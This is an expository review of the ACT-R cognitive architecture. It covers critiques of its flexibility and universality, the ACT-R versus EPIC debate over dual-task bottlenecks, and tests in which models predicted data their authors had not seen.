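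Measures of flexibility usually vary a model's parameter values or its data. An ACT-R modeller can also write different production rules, and there is no obvious way to sample all the rules a modeller might have written. This may be one reason so few modellers report flexibility. In Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, Roberts looked back on the critique and remarked that the practice it had criticized was still going on.

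### A universal computer made of production rules

In *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* (2009), Schultheis asked what ACT-R cannot do. He imagined an experiment in which people respond more slowly in condition A than in B. If a modeller could just as easily build an ACT-R model that is slower in B, ACT-R hasn't explained why people are slower in A. He then proved that ACT-R can perform any computation.

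Schultheis's proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape and a control unit that moves along it one cell at a time. Each cell holds one symbol. At every step, the unit's current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which state it enters and which way it moves. A universal Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can, given the right starting tape. Schultheis built one with four states and six symbols in ACT-R 6.0.

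He stored the tape in ACT-R's memory for facts, with one fact for each cell, recording its symbol and its two neighbours. The goal buffer holds the current cell and the machine's state. Four production rules carry out a step: one writes the new symbol, one requests the neighbouring cell from memory, one updates that cell once it has been retrieved, and one moves it into the goal buffer. Each of the 24 combinations of state and symbol needs its own version of the four rules, so 96 rules are enough for a universal computer. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds, so a step takes 200 milliseconds plus the time to retrieve a cell.

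Schultheis also built a counter machine, which stores whole numbers in two registers. It has three instructions: add 1 to a register, go to another instruction, and subtract 1 from a register or, if the register is already zero, jump to another instruction. Marvin Minsky had proved that this is enough for a universal computer. The ACT-R version keeps both registers in the goal buffer and retrieves nothing from memory, so it runs at a different speed. It is the weaker of the two demonstrations because it uses commands that do the arithmetic in the programming language underneath ACT-R.

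Anderson had sketched a proof of universality for the first version of his theory in 1976, but the architecture had since changed a great deal, partly to reduce its computing power, so Schultheis had to establish the result again. He also concluded that a modeller can make ACT-R compute any function in a wide range of times, and perhaps in any time at all, because universal machines differ enormously in how long they take to compute the same thing and ACT-R can imitate many of them. A theory of the mind should instead predict times close to those people take.

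### From universality to emptiness

Newell thought that a system with human-level intelligence had to be universal. People can learn to do almost anything, including jobs such as air-traffic control that nothing in their evolution prepared them for. A patient person with a pencil, a long strip of paper and a table of the 24 combinations could run the same Turing machine by hand. An architecture that couldn't do this would be an inaccurate model of people. Newell knew that people have limited memories and make slips, so he required a system that could in principle compute anything but would often fail in practice.

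Universality is also a poor measure of flexibility. A table with 20 adjustable entries, one for each average response time in an experiment, can match any set of 20 averages perfectly, although it can't compute anything. A model that consists of a universal computer running one fixed program at one fixed speed gives the same answer in the same time on every run, so a single wrong prediction refutes it. A theory's flexibility depends on how much its modellers may change after they see the data, and a proof of universality doesn't establish that.

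Such proofs also ignore time and error, which are most of what ACT-R makes predictions about. Anderson and Lebiere list several limits of the architecture, which people seem to share. It can't press a button within 100 milliseconds of seeing something it has to respond to. It can't do an addition and a multiplication together as fast as it does either one alone. It also can't remember a long list of digits that arrive at one per second, unless it has first learned a large stock of memory tricks.

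However, ACT-R limits only how fast a model can run. A modeller can always slow it down by adding rules that do nothing useful, each of which takes 50 milliseconds. If people take 600 milliseconds in condition A and 500 in condition B, adding two idle rules in A will reproduce the difference, and adding them in B instead would have reproduced the opposite result. The imagined experiment is therefore a real problem for ACT-R, although the problem can be shown without a universal machine.

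Schultheis also ran the Turing machine under favourable conditions, leaving almost every parameter at its default value. The defaults in ACT-R 6.0 switch off both forgetting and random noise. With forgetting switched on, the model would lose track of a long tape, as people would if they tried to keep one in their heads. According to the base-level equation, a cell that the machine has used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(100⁻⁰·⁵), or −2.3. With a retrieval threshold of 0, the usual noise and no added activation from the context, ACT-R would recover that cell less than 1 per cent of the time.

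The proof thus shows what ACT-R can compute when its most distinctive psychological mechanisms are turned off. This weakens the argument from universality, but it supports another of Schultheis's complaints, that modellers can switch parts of the theory on and off as they please.

### Programming languages and compliancy

Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist, argued in 2003 that cognitive architectures are high-level languages for writing theories, not theories themselves. Nobody treats an algorithm's good performance as evidence for the programming language it is written in, and Tadepalli thought a successful model was no better as evidence for ACT-R. Since universal architectures can all simulate one another, though at different speeds, he doubted that researchers could collect enough data to choose between them. He advised researchers to make claims only about the parts of a model that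 produce its results, which is close to Cooper and Shallice's remedy for irrelevant specification.

But variation in speed is a large exception, because response times are so much of the evidence. Unlike the definition of an ordinary programming language, ACT-R includes the claims that every step takes 50 milliseconds and that stored values fade at a certain rate. Tadepalli's comparison is fair to a model whose author has worked around these claims, but not to one whose predictions depend on them.

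Richard Young, a psychologist who had worked on the problem with Andrew Howes, proposed the term "compliancy" for this difference. It is the degree to which a task model lets the architecture, rather than the added knowledge, determine behaviour. Most of the credit or blame for a highly compliant model's performance belongs to the architecture, but it belongs to the modeller if the added rules override the architecture's tendencies. Young wanted compliancy to replace universality as a criterion, because universality is all or nothing. An architecture should need little forcing to do what people find easy, and much more as tasks get harder for them.

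By this standard, a Turing machine made of 96 handwritten rules, with forgetting switched off, is evidence about its programmer rather than about ACT-R. Schultheis anticipated this objection and replied that nobody had clearly defined which models are in the spirit of ACT-R, and that a theory of fixed mechanisms should rule out implausible models without relying on modellers to follow a code of conduct.

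His point about definitions is a good one. Young admitted that the idea needed careful work. Anderson and Lebiere welcomed it but noted that he hadn't explained what makes one model more compliant than another. Still, an architecture shouldn't be expected to prevent every implausible model by itself. People can pause on purpose before they answer, so an accurate architecture has to permit pointless delays. To rule out a model with idle rules, a theory also needs an account of which rules people would learn.

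In 2007 Jones, Lebiere and Crossman studied the programming patterns that ACT-R and Soar encourage or require, and found that each pattern leads fairly directly to changes in a model's decision times, memory access and error rates. For example, an ACT-R model that needs several facts has to retrieve them one after another, because its retrieval buffer holds only one, and each retrieval takes time and may fail. If a pattern like this makes a model match human data, the match is partly due to the architecture.

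### The Newell test and forbidden results

Tadepalli and Young were both responding to the Newell test, twelve criteria that Anderson and Lebiere drew from Newell's lists. A theory that met all of them would describe a system that behaves flexibly, runs in real time, adapts to its circumstances, uses vast knowledge, copes with the unexpected, combines different kinds of knowledge and uses language. The theory would also explain consciousness, learning and child development, make sense in light of evolution, and correspond to mechanisms in the brain.

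Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R on each criterion relative to its performance on the others. It did best on real-time performance and worst on evolution, and its other weak areas were language, consciousness, development and the brain. Every theory graded this way gets the same set of grades, so a poor theory gets as many good ones as an excellent theory. The grades can show where a theory needs work but not that it is false. Accuracy in predicting data isn't among the twelve criteria because it wasn't on Newell's lists. Anderson and Lebiere suggested that a final version of the scheme might give accuracy half the weight.

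Taatgen thought the test did too little to exclude false predictions and wanted each criterion to rule something out. For real-time performance, a theory should predict human times and no others, and each parameter that rescales time weakens it. For learning, a theory should specify how people acquired every piece of knowledge in a model, so that researchers can reject models containing knowledge nobody could learn. This requirement would exclude the 96 rules of the Turing machine unless ACT-R could acquire them from instructions and practice. It would also exclude idle rules unless something in the task taught people to pause.

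Taatgen's best example of something that ACT-R forbids comes from a model he had built with Anderson of how children learn English past tenses. At first, the model can either recall a verb's past tense or recall another verb, such as "live" and "lived", and copy the pattern. With practice, ACT-R turns the copying into a general rule that adds "-ed". For a while the model overuses this rule, as children do when they say "breaked". Its memories of the irregular forms gradually become strong enough that it recalls them instead of applying the rule.

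Only common verbs can stay irregular in this model, because a rare form fades before the model uses it again. A verb that comes up a hundred times as often as another over the same period has a base level higher by about ln 100, or 4.6, which is a very large difference. Irregular forms also tend to be shorter, which saves the most effort in verbs that people use often. ACT-R is therefore incompatible with a language in which common words are regular and rare ones are irregular.

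This is the kind of prohibition that critics had asked for, and it follows from how ACT-R's memory and learning work, but it supports ACT-R less than it seems to. The most irregular English verbs, such as "be", "have" and "go", are well known to be among the most common, so the result was no surprise. Tadepalli added that any system that learns in a noisy environment needs more examples to learn an exception than to learn a rule. A prohibition strongly supports a theory only if rival theories permit what it forbids. If nine out of ten equally credible rivals make the same prediction as ACT-R and the tenth forbids it, a success multiplies the odds for ACT-R by only 1.11, however many imaginary languages ACT-R rules out.

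Anderson and Lebiere agreed that people should ask Tadepalli's question more often, and pointed to details that set their model apart from most others. The model learns without anyone correcting it, from verbs that occur about as often as children hear them. Its misuse of "-ed" appears fairly suddenly and disappears slowly, as it does in children.

They answered the general demand for refutation with a remark they remembered from Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator. Simon used to say that anyone who only wanted to know whether the theory was wrong could go home, because he wanted to find out how it was wrong and how to improve it. That is a reasonable attitude towards a theory that covers so much, but researchers then need a way to tell improvements from changes that only protect the theory from refutation.

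### Core, belt and progress

The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* has an everyday example of a theory surviving a failed test. Someone believes coffee makes people alert and uses a game to measure alertness. Coffee makes some people jittery, so on average they play worse after drinking it. Many people would keep the belief and blame the game. In Lakatos's terms, the belief about coffee belongs to the core, the assumptions that researchers in a programme will not give up. The assumption that the game measures alertness belongs to the protective belt, which researchers may change to save the core.

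Changing the belt can be good science. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later proposed another planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the discrepancy. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to argue that protecting a theory in this way can be rational when people have strong prior confidence in the central theory and favour extra assumptions that make the odd observation probable.

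Suppose researchers are 90 per cent confident in a core theory and 60 per cent confident in an assumption from its protective belt, and they then observe something that the two together rule out. If every other combination makes the observation equally likely, confidence in the core falls only to 78 per cent, while confidence in the assumption falls to 13 per cent. After two more such failures, each involving a new assumption that also starts at 60 per cent, confidence in the core falls to 59 per cent and then to 37 per cent. Repeated failures can therefore make a core theory less credible even if no single experiment can refute it, provided that researchers keep track of them.

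Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, argued that researchers can develop an architecture scientifically even if they can't falsify it directly, as long as they broadly follow Lakatos's principles. They need rules about which parts to leave alone and a strategy for changing the rest, and others can judge the research programme by how well the rules and strategy guide its development. Newell had defended Soar by appealing to Lakatos, but Cooper found that Soar followed Lakatos's principles only loosely.

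Schultheis, who built on this analysis, calls a change to the belt theoretically progressive if it allows the programme to account for more phenomena than before, and calls the programme empirically progressive if experiments confirm its predictions. Lakatos was stricter and required the new version to predict something novel. His standard is better for this purpose, because a change that only makes a theory more flexible also allows it to account for more phenomena.

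ACT-R's developers have never divided their theory into Lakatos's core and belt. Cooper found a natural candidate for the core in the "preconceived notions" that Anderson set out in 1976, such as the distinction between knowing facts and knowing procedures, which have not changed since. Almost everything else belongs to the belt, including the equations for retrieving facts and choosing rules. ACT-R's most exact predictions therefore come from parts that its developers could replace without giving up the core.

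Removing the goal stack does well by either standard of progress. ACT-R had one mechanism fewer but could now explain the pattern of errors in the Tower of Hanoi, and eye-movement data separately supported the change. Showing that ACT-R as a whole had improved, however, would require rebuilding the older models without the stack and checking that they still fitted their data. Schultheis found that modellers rarely do this when the architecture changes, and that in 2008 some were still publishing work that used versions 4 and 5. The same doubt applies to version 6, which substantially changed the formula for a rule's utility.

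He then reviewed all 35 papers from 2007 and 2008 on the ACT-R website that presented models. In 17 of them, the modellers had considerably changed the belt, for instance by altering or adding a module. Version 6.0 also had about 50 parameters, and only a few came with general advice on how to set them. Some switch whole mechanisms on or off, and ten independent switches of this kind would produce 1,024 versions of a theory.

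These counts are only a rough guide to flexibility. Modellers can leave most parameters at their defaults, and one parameter can add more flexibility than fifty others. For example, a sine wave with an adjustable frequency can pass arbitrarily close to almost any finite set of points between its peaks and troughs. Schultheis does not define "considerably", and a new module may reflect a real discovery. The figures are also old, since the architecture had reached version 7 by 2019 (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, *ACT-R*).

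Even so, these changes to the architecture undermine the argument from breadth. About half of the models change the architecture, so 35 good fits are not 35 successes for a single theory. Some of the changes may be compatible with one another, but researchers can find out only by combining them in one version and rerunning all the models. By Lakatos's standard, parts of ACT-R's history are progressive, but the theory as a whole has not been shown to progress.

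Changes to the belt can also hide the differences between rival cores. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes an experiment by Cooper, Peter Yule and John Fox in which people diagnosed imaginary patients. Participants could ask about symptoms such as a headache or a temperature before naming the disease, and they learned from feedback which symptoms usually went with which disease. Cooper, Yule and Fox compared the participants' behaviour with three kinds of model. One updated probabilities by Bayes' theorem, one strengthened and weakened associations, and one tested hypotheses.

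All three models reproduced the main results with suitable additions. The Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities for every symptom and a bias towards questions that would confirm its current hypothesis. The associative model needed strongly negative starting associations and some noise, which gave recent cases more influence. The hypothesis-testing model needed a confirmation-seeking strategy and a working memory that faded with time. Each addition is psychologically plausible, but with all of them in place, behaviour in this task could not distinguish the three theories. To distinguish them, experimenters would need a result on which the models still disagree after such additions, or modellers would have to choose the additions before seeing the data.

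## ACT-R and EPIC: opposite mechanisms, the same dual-task data

ACT-R and a rival architecture, EPIC, differ on whether a person can choose two responses at the same moment. ACT-R fires one production rule at a time, so one choice may have to wait for another. EPIC, short for "executive-process interactive control", can fire any number of rules at once. Several groups tried to settle the question by giving people two tasks at once and timing them, but the results ruled out neither architecture.

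### Answering two signals

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. A moment later a letter appears on a screen, and the person presses a key to show the letter's position. The instructions give the tone priority. People answer the tone equally fast whatever the gap between the signals, but they answer the letter slowly when the gap is short. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

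The usual explanation is a central bottleneck, meaning that people can see, hear, speak and move at the same time but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds for perceiving, 150 for choosing a response and 100 for carrying it out. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but is busy choosing the response to the tone until 250. The keypress then comes at 500, which is 450 milliseconds after the letter appeared. If the letter appears at 100 instead, the keypress still comes at 500, so the response time falls to 400. Each extra millisecond between the signals shortens the wait by a millisecond, and the results of most experiments are very close to this.

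Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance*, argued instead that people can apply separate sets of rules to two tasks simultaneously. In EPIC, the delay comes from strategy. The experimenter has asked people to respond to the tone first, so they hold back the keypress until their answer to the tone is under way. When the letter appears later, they hold back the keypress for less time, so EPIC predicts the same millisecond-for-millisecond saving.

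The two explanations seem to predict different results when the letter task is harder. If choosing the key takes longer, a bottleneck should delay the response by the full extra time at every gap. In EPIC, people can make the longer choice while they are holding back anyway, so part of the extra time should disappear at short gaps. EPIC's supporters found this pattern in 1999, when scrambling the key assignments slowed people by about 90 milliseconds at the longest gap but only about 40 at the shortest.

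In *Serial Modules in Parallel*, Byrne and Anderson (2001) then reproduced the result in ACT-R using EPIC's strategy. In their model, a rule sends the spoken answer to the speech module, and while that module prepares it, the rule system is free to choose which key to press. They set the model's parameters using only data from the longest gap, and the model predicted the smaller slowdown at short gaps fairly accurately. The finding is therefore evidence that people hold back responses, but not that they choose two at once.

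### Interference that practice almost removes

If the delay comes from strategy, it should vanish when people have no reason to postpone either response. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* with eight students, one of whom they excluded for making too many errors. The students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, middle or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show the position of a circle. When a trial included both the tone and the circle, they came at the same time. Neither task had priority, and students earned money for fast, correct answers.

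In the first session that combined the tasks, doing both at once delayed the keypress by 46 milliseconds and the spoken answer by 121, compared with sessions of one task alone. Three sessions later the delays were 4 and 11 milliseconds, and neither differed reliably from zero. Schumacher and colleagues argued that a bottleneck would have kept at least one delay at 100 milliseconds or more. When they told the same people to answer the tone first and varied the gap between the two stimuli, a large delay returned.

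However, the 11-millisecond slowdown had a standard error of about 10 milliseconds, so the data are also compatible with a true slowdown of 30 milliseconds. The experiment is strong evidence against a long bottleneck but weak evidence against a short one. The tone task also took much longer than the circle task, so people might have finished choosing the key before they began choosing the word.

Schumacher and colleagues therefore gave 11 new students a harder version with four positions and scrambled keys, which took about as long as the tone task. After six sessions, doing both tasks together slowed five students by an average of about 14 milliseconds, two by about 50 and four by about 170. In EPIC's terms, some people schedule the tasks daringly and others cautiously. But Schumacher and colleagues inferred these strategies from the same response times that the strategies were meant to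 explain. Students who slowed down more also tended to be slower at each task alone, so some of them may simply have learned less.

*Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice* (Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry, 2002) reports four experiments designed to rule out the remaining alternative explanations. In the first, nine people practised six of the nine possible pairs of tone and position and then met the other three. They responded to the new pairs without delay, so they had not simply memorised a joint response to each pair. Seven of them continued through the later experiments, in which the researchers made the circle harder to pick out, changed which keys went with which positions, and started one signal 50 milliseconds before the other. These changes should have made the two choices interfere with each other at least some of the time, but the interference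 stayed very small. Hazeltine and colleagues concluded that the practised tasks did not share a bottleneck.

### One trial in milliseconds

ACT-R has a bottleneck but still predicts almost no interference. *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing* (Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne, 2005) assumes that a practised person needs three rules for a trial. One rule starts encoding both signals, a second turns the position into a keypress, and a third turns the tone into a word. With the model's average durations, a trial that begins at time zero runs as follows.

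| Stage | Circle and key (ms) | Tone and voice (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule starts both encodings | 0–50 | 0–50 |
| A module encodes the signal | 50–100 | 50–180 |
| A rule chooses the response | 100–150 | 180–230 |
| A module carries out the response | 150–250 | 230–280 |

The rule for the circle finishes 30 milliseconds before the tone is ready, so neither task waits. EPIC with the same durations would produce the same response times, 250 and 280 milliseconds, because its ability to fire both rules at once makes no difference when only one is ready at a time.

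Anderson and colleagues estimated two of these durations from the data, the times for encoding the tone and triggering the voice recorder. They also used 50 milliseconds for encoding a position, although ACT-R's standard value is 85. With the standard value, the two rules would overlap, but only by 5 milliseconds.

The harder case for ACT-R is the experiment in which both tasks took about the same time. Suppose that both encodings last 130 milliseconds. If they always lasted exactly that long, the two rules would always be ready together, one would wait 50 milliseconds, and the average cost would be 25 per task. Anderson and colleagues assumed instead that each encoding varies independently and evenly between 65 and 195 milliseconds. A task then waits only when its encoding finishes within 50 milliseconds after the other's. The expected delay is

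(8/13 × 5/13 × 25) + (5/13 × 2.5/13 × 33.3) = 8.4 ms

The first bracket covers trials in which the other encoding finishes by 145 milliseconds, which leaves the full 50-millisecond window for a collision. The second covers trials in which it finishes later, which shortens the window. Altogether, a task waits on about 31 per cent of trials, for 27 milliseconds on average.

Hazeltine and colleagues had found that doing both tasks at once slowed responses to the tone by 19 milliseconds and to the circle by 1, an average of 10. That average is close to ACT-R's prediction, but this calculation predicts the same slowdown for both tasks. Anderson and colleagues suspect that people still encoded the circle slightly sooner, but their full simulation of the fourth experiment also predicted a small slowdown on the circle task that people did not show.

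They admit that their assumption about variability is somewhat arbitrary, but they could check it. In the fourth experiment, the interval between the two responses had an average standard deviation of 58 milliseconds in both the model and the data. The model also reproduced a pattern that had puzzled Hazeltine and colleagues. Fast keypresses tended to go with fast spoken answers, but not when the tone came first. In ACT-R, a tone that comes first reaches the bottleneck at about the same time as the circle, so a quick response to one can delay the response to the other. This pattern is more specific evidence for a bottleneck than the small average slowdowns are, although it comes from only seven people.

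ACT-R also explains why the interference starts out larger. At first the model stores its instructions as facts and needs 13 rules to interpret them for each task, so the tasks constantly interfere with each other. With practice, ACT-R merges pairs of rules until one rule per task remains. The average interference fell from roughly 50 to 10 milliseconds in both the simulation and the data. Anderson and colleagues adjusted a noise parameter to the learning data to get this fit.

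Anderson and colleagues were surprised by how well the model did. In 2004, Anderson's group had written that ACT-R could not capture all of these results. If an architecture's builders can be wrong about which data it can fit, others can hardly judge which results would have counted against it. Anderson and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that the experiments cannot rule out a brief bottleneck, and that theories with and without one will be difficult to distinguish.

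### Mimicry

Psychologists had met this difficulty before. In 1966 Saul Sternberg proposed that people search a memorised list one item at a time, to explain why response times rise in a straight line as the list gets longer. According to *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990), Sternberg's data ruled out a significant class of parallel models, but some parallel models can produce the same straight line.

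Suppose a serial search takes an average of 40 milliseconds per item, or 160 for four items. A parallel search could start on all four at once, dividing a fixed capacity among them. The first item finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds and its share of capacity passes to the other three. Another then finishes every 40 milliseconds on average, so the search also ends at an average of 160. If the time for each item follows an exponential distribution, the total times of the two searches have exactly the same distribution.

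Townsend thought that researchers could and should distinguish serial from parallel processing. One way is to slow two processes separately and then together. If each normally takes 500 milliseconds and a harder signal adds 100, making both signals harder adds 200 to the total in a serial system but only 100 in a parallel one. This works only if slowing one process doesn't affect the other, which may not be true when they share capacity.

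Anderson had made a more general argument before he developed ACT-R, when psychologists were debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978), he argued that nobody can test a representation without also specifying the processes that use it, because very different representations can predict the same behaviour if each is paired with suitable processes.

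For example, people take longer to recognise a shape the further it has turned from upright. In one theory, they rotate an internal picture at 60 degrees a second. In another, they store the statement "the shape is at 120 degrees" and lower the number by one degree 60 times a second. Both theories predict that a shape at 120 degrees takes two seconds. Anderson's general method translates every state of one theory into a state of the other. Whenever the original theory changes a state, the imitating theory translates its own state back, makes the same change and translates the result forward again. He concluded that only decisive physiological data could establish whether images are pictures or statements, although simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice.

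Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. He disputed the assumption that the translation can always run in both directions. For example, a list that records only that the knight attacks the king doesn't contain enough information to rebuild a picture showing where every piece stands, so the imitation fails. Hayes-Roth also denied that an imitating theory is as credible as the theory it imitates. A turning picture has to pass through the angles in between, but the statement theory of rotation gives no reason why the number should change one degree at a time instead of jumping straight to zero.

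These objections are good and limit what Anderson's argument shows. Every science faces rival theories that someone could construct in principle. The problem is serious when the rival already exists and its assumptions have their own justification, as is true of both EPIC and ACT-R. The two are hard to separate because practice leaves very little central processing to observe, and because EPIC's modellers can always assume that people choose to delay a response. Recordings of internal steps could help, though researchers who can inspect every part of a neural network still find different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour.

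### Data that could separate them

A test needs tasks that keep people thinking for much longer than 50 milliseconds. Byrne and Anderson ran three such experiments. In one, 34 students saw three digits, such as 3 4 7. They pressed a key to show whether the first two added up to the last, and said aloud the sum or product of the outer two. Half the students could answer in either order. On average, the later answer took 57 milliseconds longer than the combined time of the two tasks done separately. Another experiment, in which 44 students classified a pattern and checked a sum, also showed little sign of overlap between the tasks.

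ACT-R predicts this because its rules have to wait for one another and for facts from memory. EPIC can also fit it if people choose to do the tasks one after the other. Byrne and Anderson thought it unlikely that their students had chosen to do so, since it would only have kept them in the laboratory longer, but they did not claim to have disproved EPIC. The students in their arithmetic experiment had also done only 320 trials with both tasks, fewer than half as many as the people in Schumacher's first experiment.

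Long practice with demanding tasks is therefore the more important test, and it has been run at least once. In *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice*, six students repeatedly updated a number and a position held in memory. After 24 sessions, doing both updates together took only as long as the slower one alone. This favours EPIC if each update still required several rules or a retrieval from memory, but ACT-R could also explain it if practice had reduced each update to a single rule.

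Another result is hard for both architectures to explain. In the University of Iowa's *Dual-task Inference*, Hazeltine describes a follow-up that swapped the usual pairings, so that people pressed keys in response to tones and spoke in response to what they saw. The signals and responses were very similar to the earlier ones, and each task alone took almost the same time. Practice had essentially removed the interference with the usual pairings, but with the swapped pairings it lasted throughout training. A bottleneck that depends only on how long each stage lasts should affect both pairings about equally, and EPIC's unlimited rules should be able to handle either. Hazeltine proposed that people choose responses one at a time at first and in parallel after practice, but that the two choices still interfere if they use similar internal codes.

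*Localizing practice effects in dual-task performance* looked for the bottleneck in brain activity, using an electrical signal that marks when people finish choosing a response. After five sessions, the tasks interfered less with each other. The simplest explanation was that their central stages had become shorter, which didn't require people to choose both responses in parallel. This fits ACT-R's account of learning, but the instructions gave one task priority, and EPIC expects people to delay the other task in that case. *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* found signs that people shift towards parallel processing when short gaps between tasks become more likely, so at least some of the waiting seems to be strategic.

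Such results would be a clear test only if EPIC's modellers stated in advance when people will hold back, and ACT-R's modellers stated in advance how many rules and retrievals each task will still need after practice. Neither side did this for the main experiments, and Anderson and colleagues built their model only after Hazeltine's data appeared.

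## Architectures asked to predict results their authors had not seen

Modellers who commit to a model before they see the results cannot adjust it to fit them. This removes one of Roberts and Pashler's reasons for distrusting a good fit. But a correct prediction is still weak evidence for the model if everyone expected the result or a much simpler model predicts it equally well.

Supporters of cognitive architectures have tested their models on results they had not seen by estimating a parameter from a person's performance in one task and using it to predict the same person's performance in another. They have also entered contests whose organisers kept some of the data secret.

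### One person's capacity in two tasks

In ACT-R, the items a person is attending to share a limited amount of activation to pass on, W, which is 1 by default. Attending to more items therefore makes retrieval slower and less reliable. Lovett, Daily and Reder proposed in *A Source Activation Theory of Working Memory* (2000) that W differs between people but stays roughly constant for each person. If so, a person's W, estimated from one task, should help predict their scores on another.

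Twenty people did two memory tasks. In the first, they read aloud strings of letters that each ended in a digit, with the characters appearing at two per second. After three to six strings, they tried to recall the final digits in order. The pace and the reading aloud made it hard to use memory tricks. The second task was the n-back, in which people watch a long sequence of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter one, two or three places earlier. In an easier version, they judge only whether each letter matches a fixed target.

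For the digit task, Lovett and colleagues reused the model and settings from Daily, Lovett and Reder's *Modeling individual differences in working memory performance* and estimated only W for each person. They then built an n-back model and, with W set to 1, adjusted its retrieval threshold to fit the group's average scores. They then inserted each person's W from the digit task into the n-back model and changed nothing else.

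The resulting predictions accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in individual n-back scores. Estimating W again from the n-back scores themselves did no better, so the values from the digit task worked just as well. With W at its default of 1 for everyone, the predictions accounted for 68 per cent, so the individual estimates explained about a third of the remaining variance. Much of the 68 per cent probably reflects everyone getting worse as n rises, which almost any model of memory would predict.

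These figures come from only nine people. The other 11 reported that they had judged each letter by whether it felt familiar, without keeping a list in mind, and the model doesn't cover that strategy. Lovett and colleagues had expected everyone to use the same strategy, so they excluded the 11 after collecting the data. Before modelling the n-back, they also found that W correlated with accuracy at 0.56 among the nine and 0.04 among the 11. The exclusion makes sense, since W should matter only to people holding a list in memory, but it means the test was not completely blind. With so few people, one or two could account for much of the improvement from 68 to 79 per cent.

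The result is still more direct evidence about ACT-R than most good fits are, because W is part of the architecture, not of the rules that Lovett and colleagues wrote for either task. But people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, as many theories would predict. Lovett and colleagues did not report a simple regression from one score to the other, which would have shown how much ACT-R's equations added.

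### Air-traffic control

A test is stricter when outsiders choose the task and collect the data. The US Air Force Research Laboratory arranged such a test in its Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project, which Gluck and Pew (2005) describe in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*. The Air Force wanted more realistic simulated people for its war games. A contractor, BBN Technologies, designed the experiments, and four teams modelled the same simplified air-traffic control task. Each team used a different architecture: ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG or EPIC-Soar, which combines EPIC's perception and motor control with Soar's reasoning.

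The controller watches a radar screen and exchanges messages with pilots and neighbouring controllers. An aircraft that reaches a border before the controller has dealt with it goes into a holding pattern, which adds 50 penalty points. A delay in welcoming an aircraft adds only one point a minute, so the controller has to set priorities. Gluck and Young (2001) report in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* that all four architectures approximated the trends and averages in the human data from the first round. Because the teams had handled multitasking in different ways, the Air Force had four usable models but little reason to prefer one theory.

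A later round added a learning task. Pilots asked to change altitude, and the correct answer depended on one or more of the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence. Each factor had two possible values, giving eight combinations. For some participants, a single factor determined the answer. Others had to learn a rule with exceptions, and the rest had to memorise the answers because there was no rule. BBN tested 90 people, ten for each pairing of these three conditions with three levels of workload.

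The modellers received the learning data while they were still building their models, but not the results of a final transfer test. In a symposium summary also called *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, Gluck and Pew therefore expected the models to fit the learning data fairly well, and saw the transfer test as the chance to find out whether they generalised. This is a good design because a model that memorises examples and one that looks for rules can have similar learning curves but respond differently to new cases. The summary doesn't give the transfer scores, so it is evidence that AMBR set a fair test but doesn't show whether any architecture passed it.

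### The water tank

In the Dynamic Stocks and Flows challenge, the modellers did not know which conditions they would have to predict. Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2009), in *Predicting Cognitive Performance in Open-ended Dynamic Tasks*, invited researchers to model people trying to keep the water in a simulated tank at a target level. On each turn, a person adds or removes water, while an inflow they can't control adds more. Entrants received data from four conditions in which this inflow rose or fell smoothly over 100 turns.

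While the entrants were working, the organisers tested 120 people in five new conditions. In three, the inflow repeated a short sequence. One used 1, 5, 1, 5, another used the same sequence with 1 added or subtracted at random, and the third used 0, 4, 2, 6. In the other two conditions, the inflow rose smoothly, as before, but people's decisions took longer to affect the tank.

Nine models entered the competition. In *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (2010), Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick explain that they ranked the models on two measures in each of the five conditions, the size of the errors and the correlation with individual people's results. They added up each model's ten ranks, so the best possible total was 10. David Reitter's ACT-R model won with 26, and the next three entries had 39, 40 and 41.

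Reitter's model appears to have a large lead, but no model accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variance in individual results in any condition. These low figures are partly due to the measure. Two people can use the same strategy but be one turn out of step, so even an accurate model of the strategy may not correlate with both of them.

Ranking also gave entries different places when their errors barely differed. In one of the delay conditions, the five best entries all had errors between 25,559 and 25,561 gallons, when the target was 6, probably because a few people had lost control of the tank completely and their results outweighed all the others. A simple baseline that always kept the water exactly on target would probably have scored about the same, but the organisers' table of results doesn't include one.

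The hidden conditions exposed failures that a good fit would have concealed. The entry that finished sixth had both the smallest error and the highest correlation on the sequence 1, 5, 1, 5. When the organisers added the random noise, its error rose from 2.4 gallons to more than 960 million. David Peebles and Adrian Banks, who had also entered an ACT-R model, reported a milder version of the same problem, with their model reproducing the main features of the four known conditions reasonably well but doing less well on the five hidden ones.

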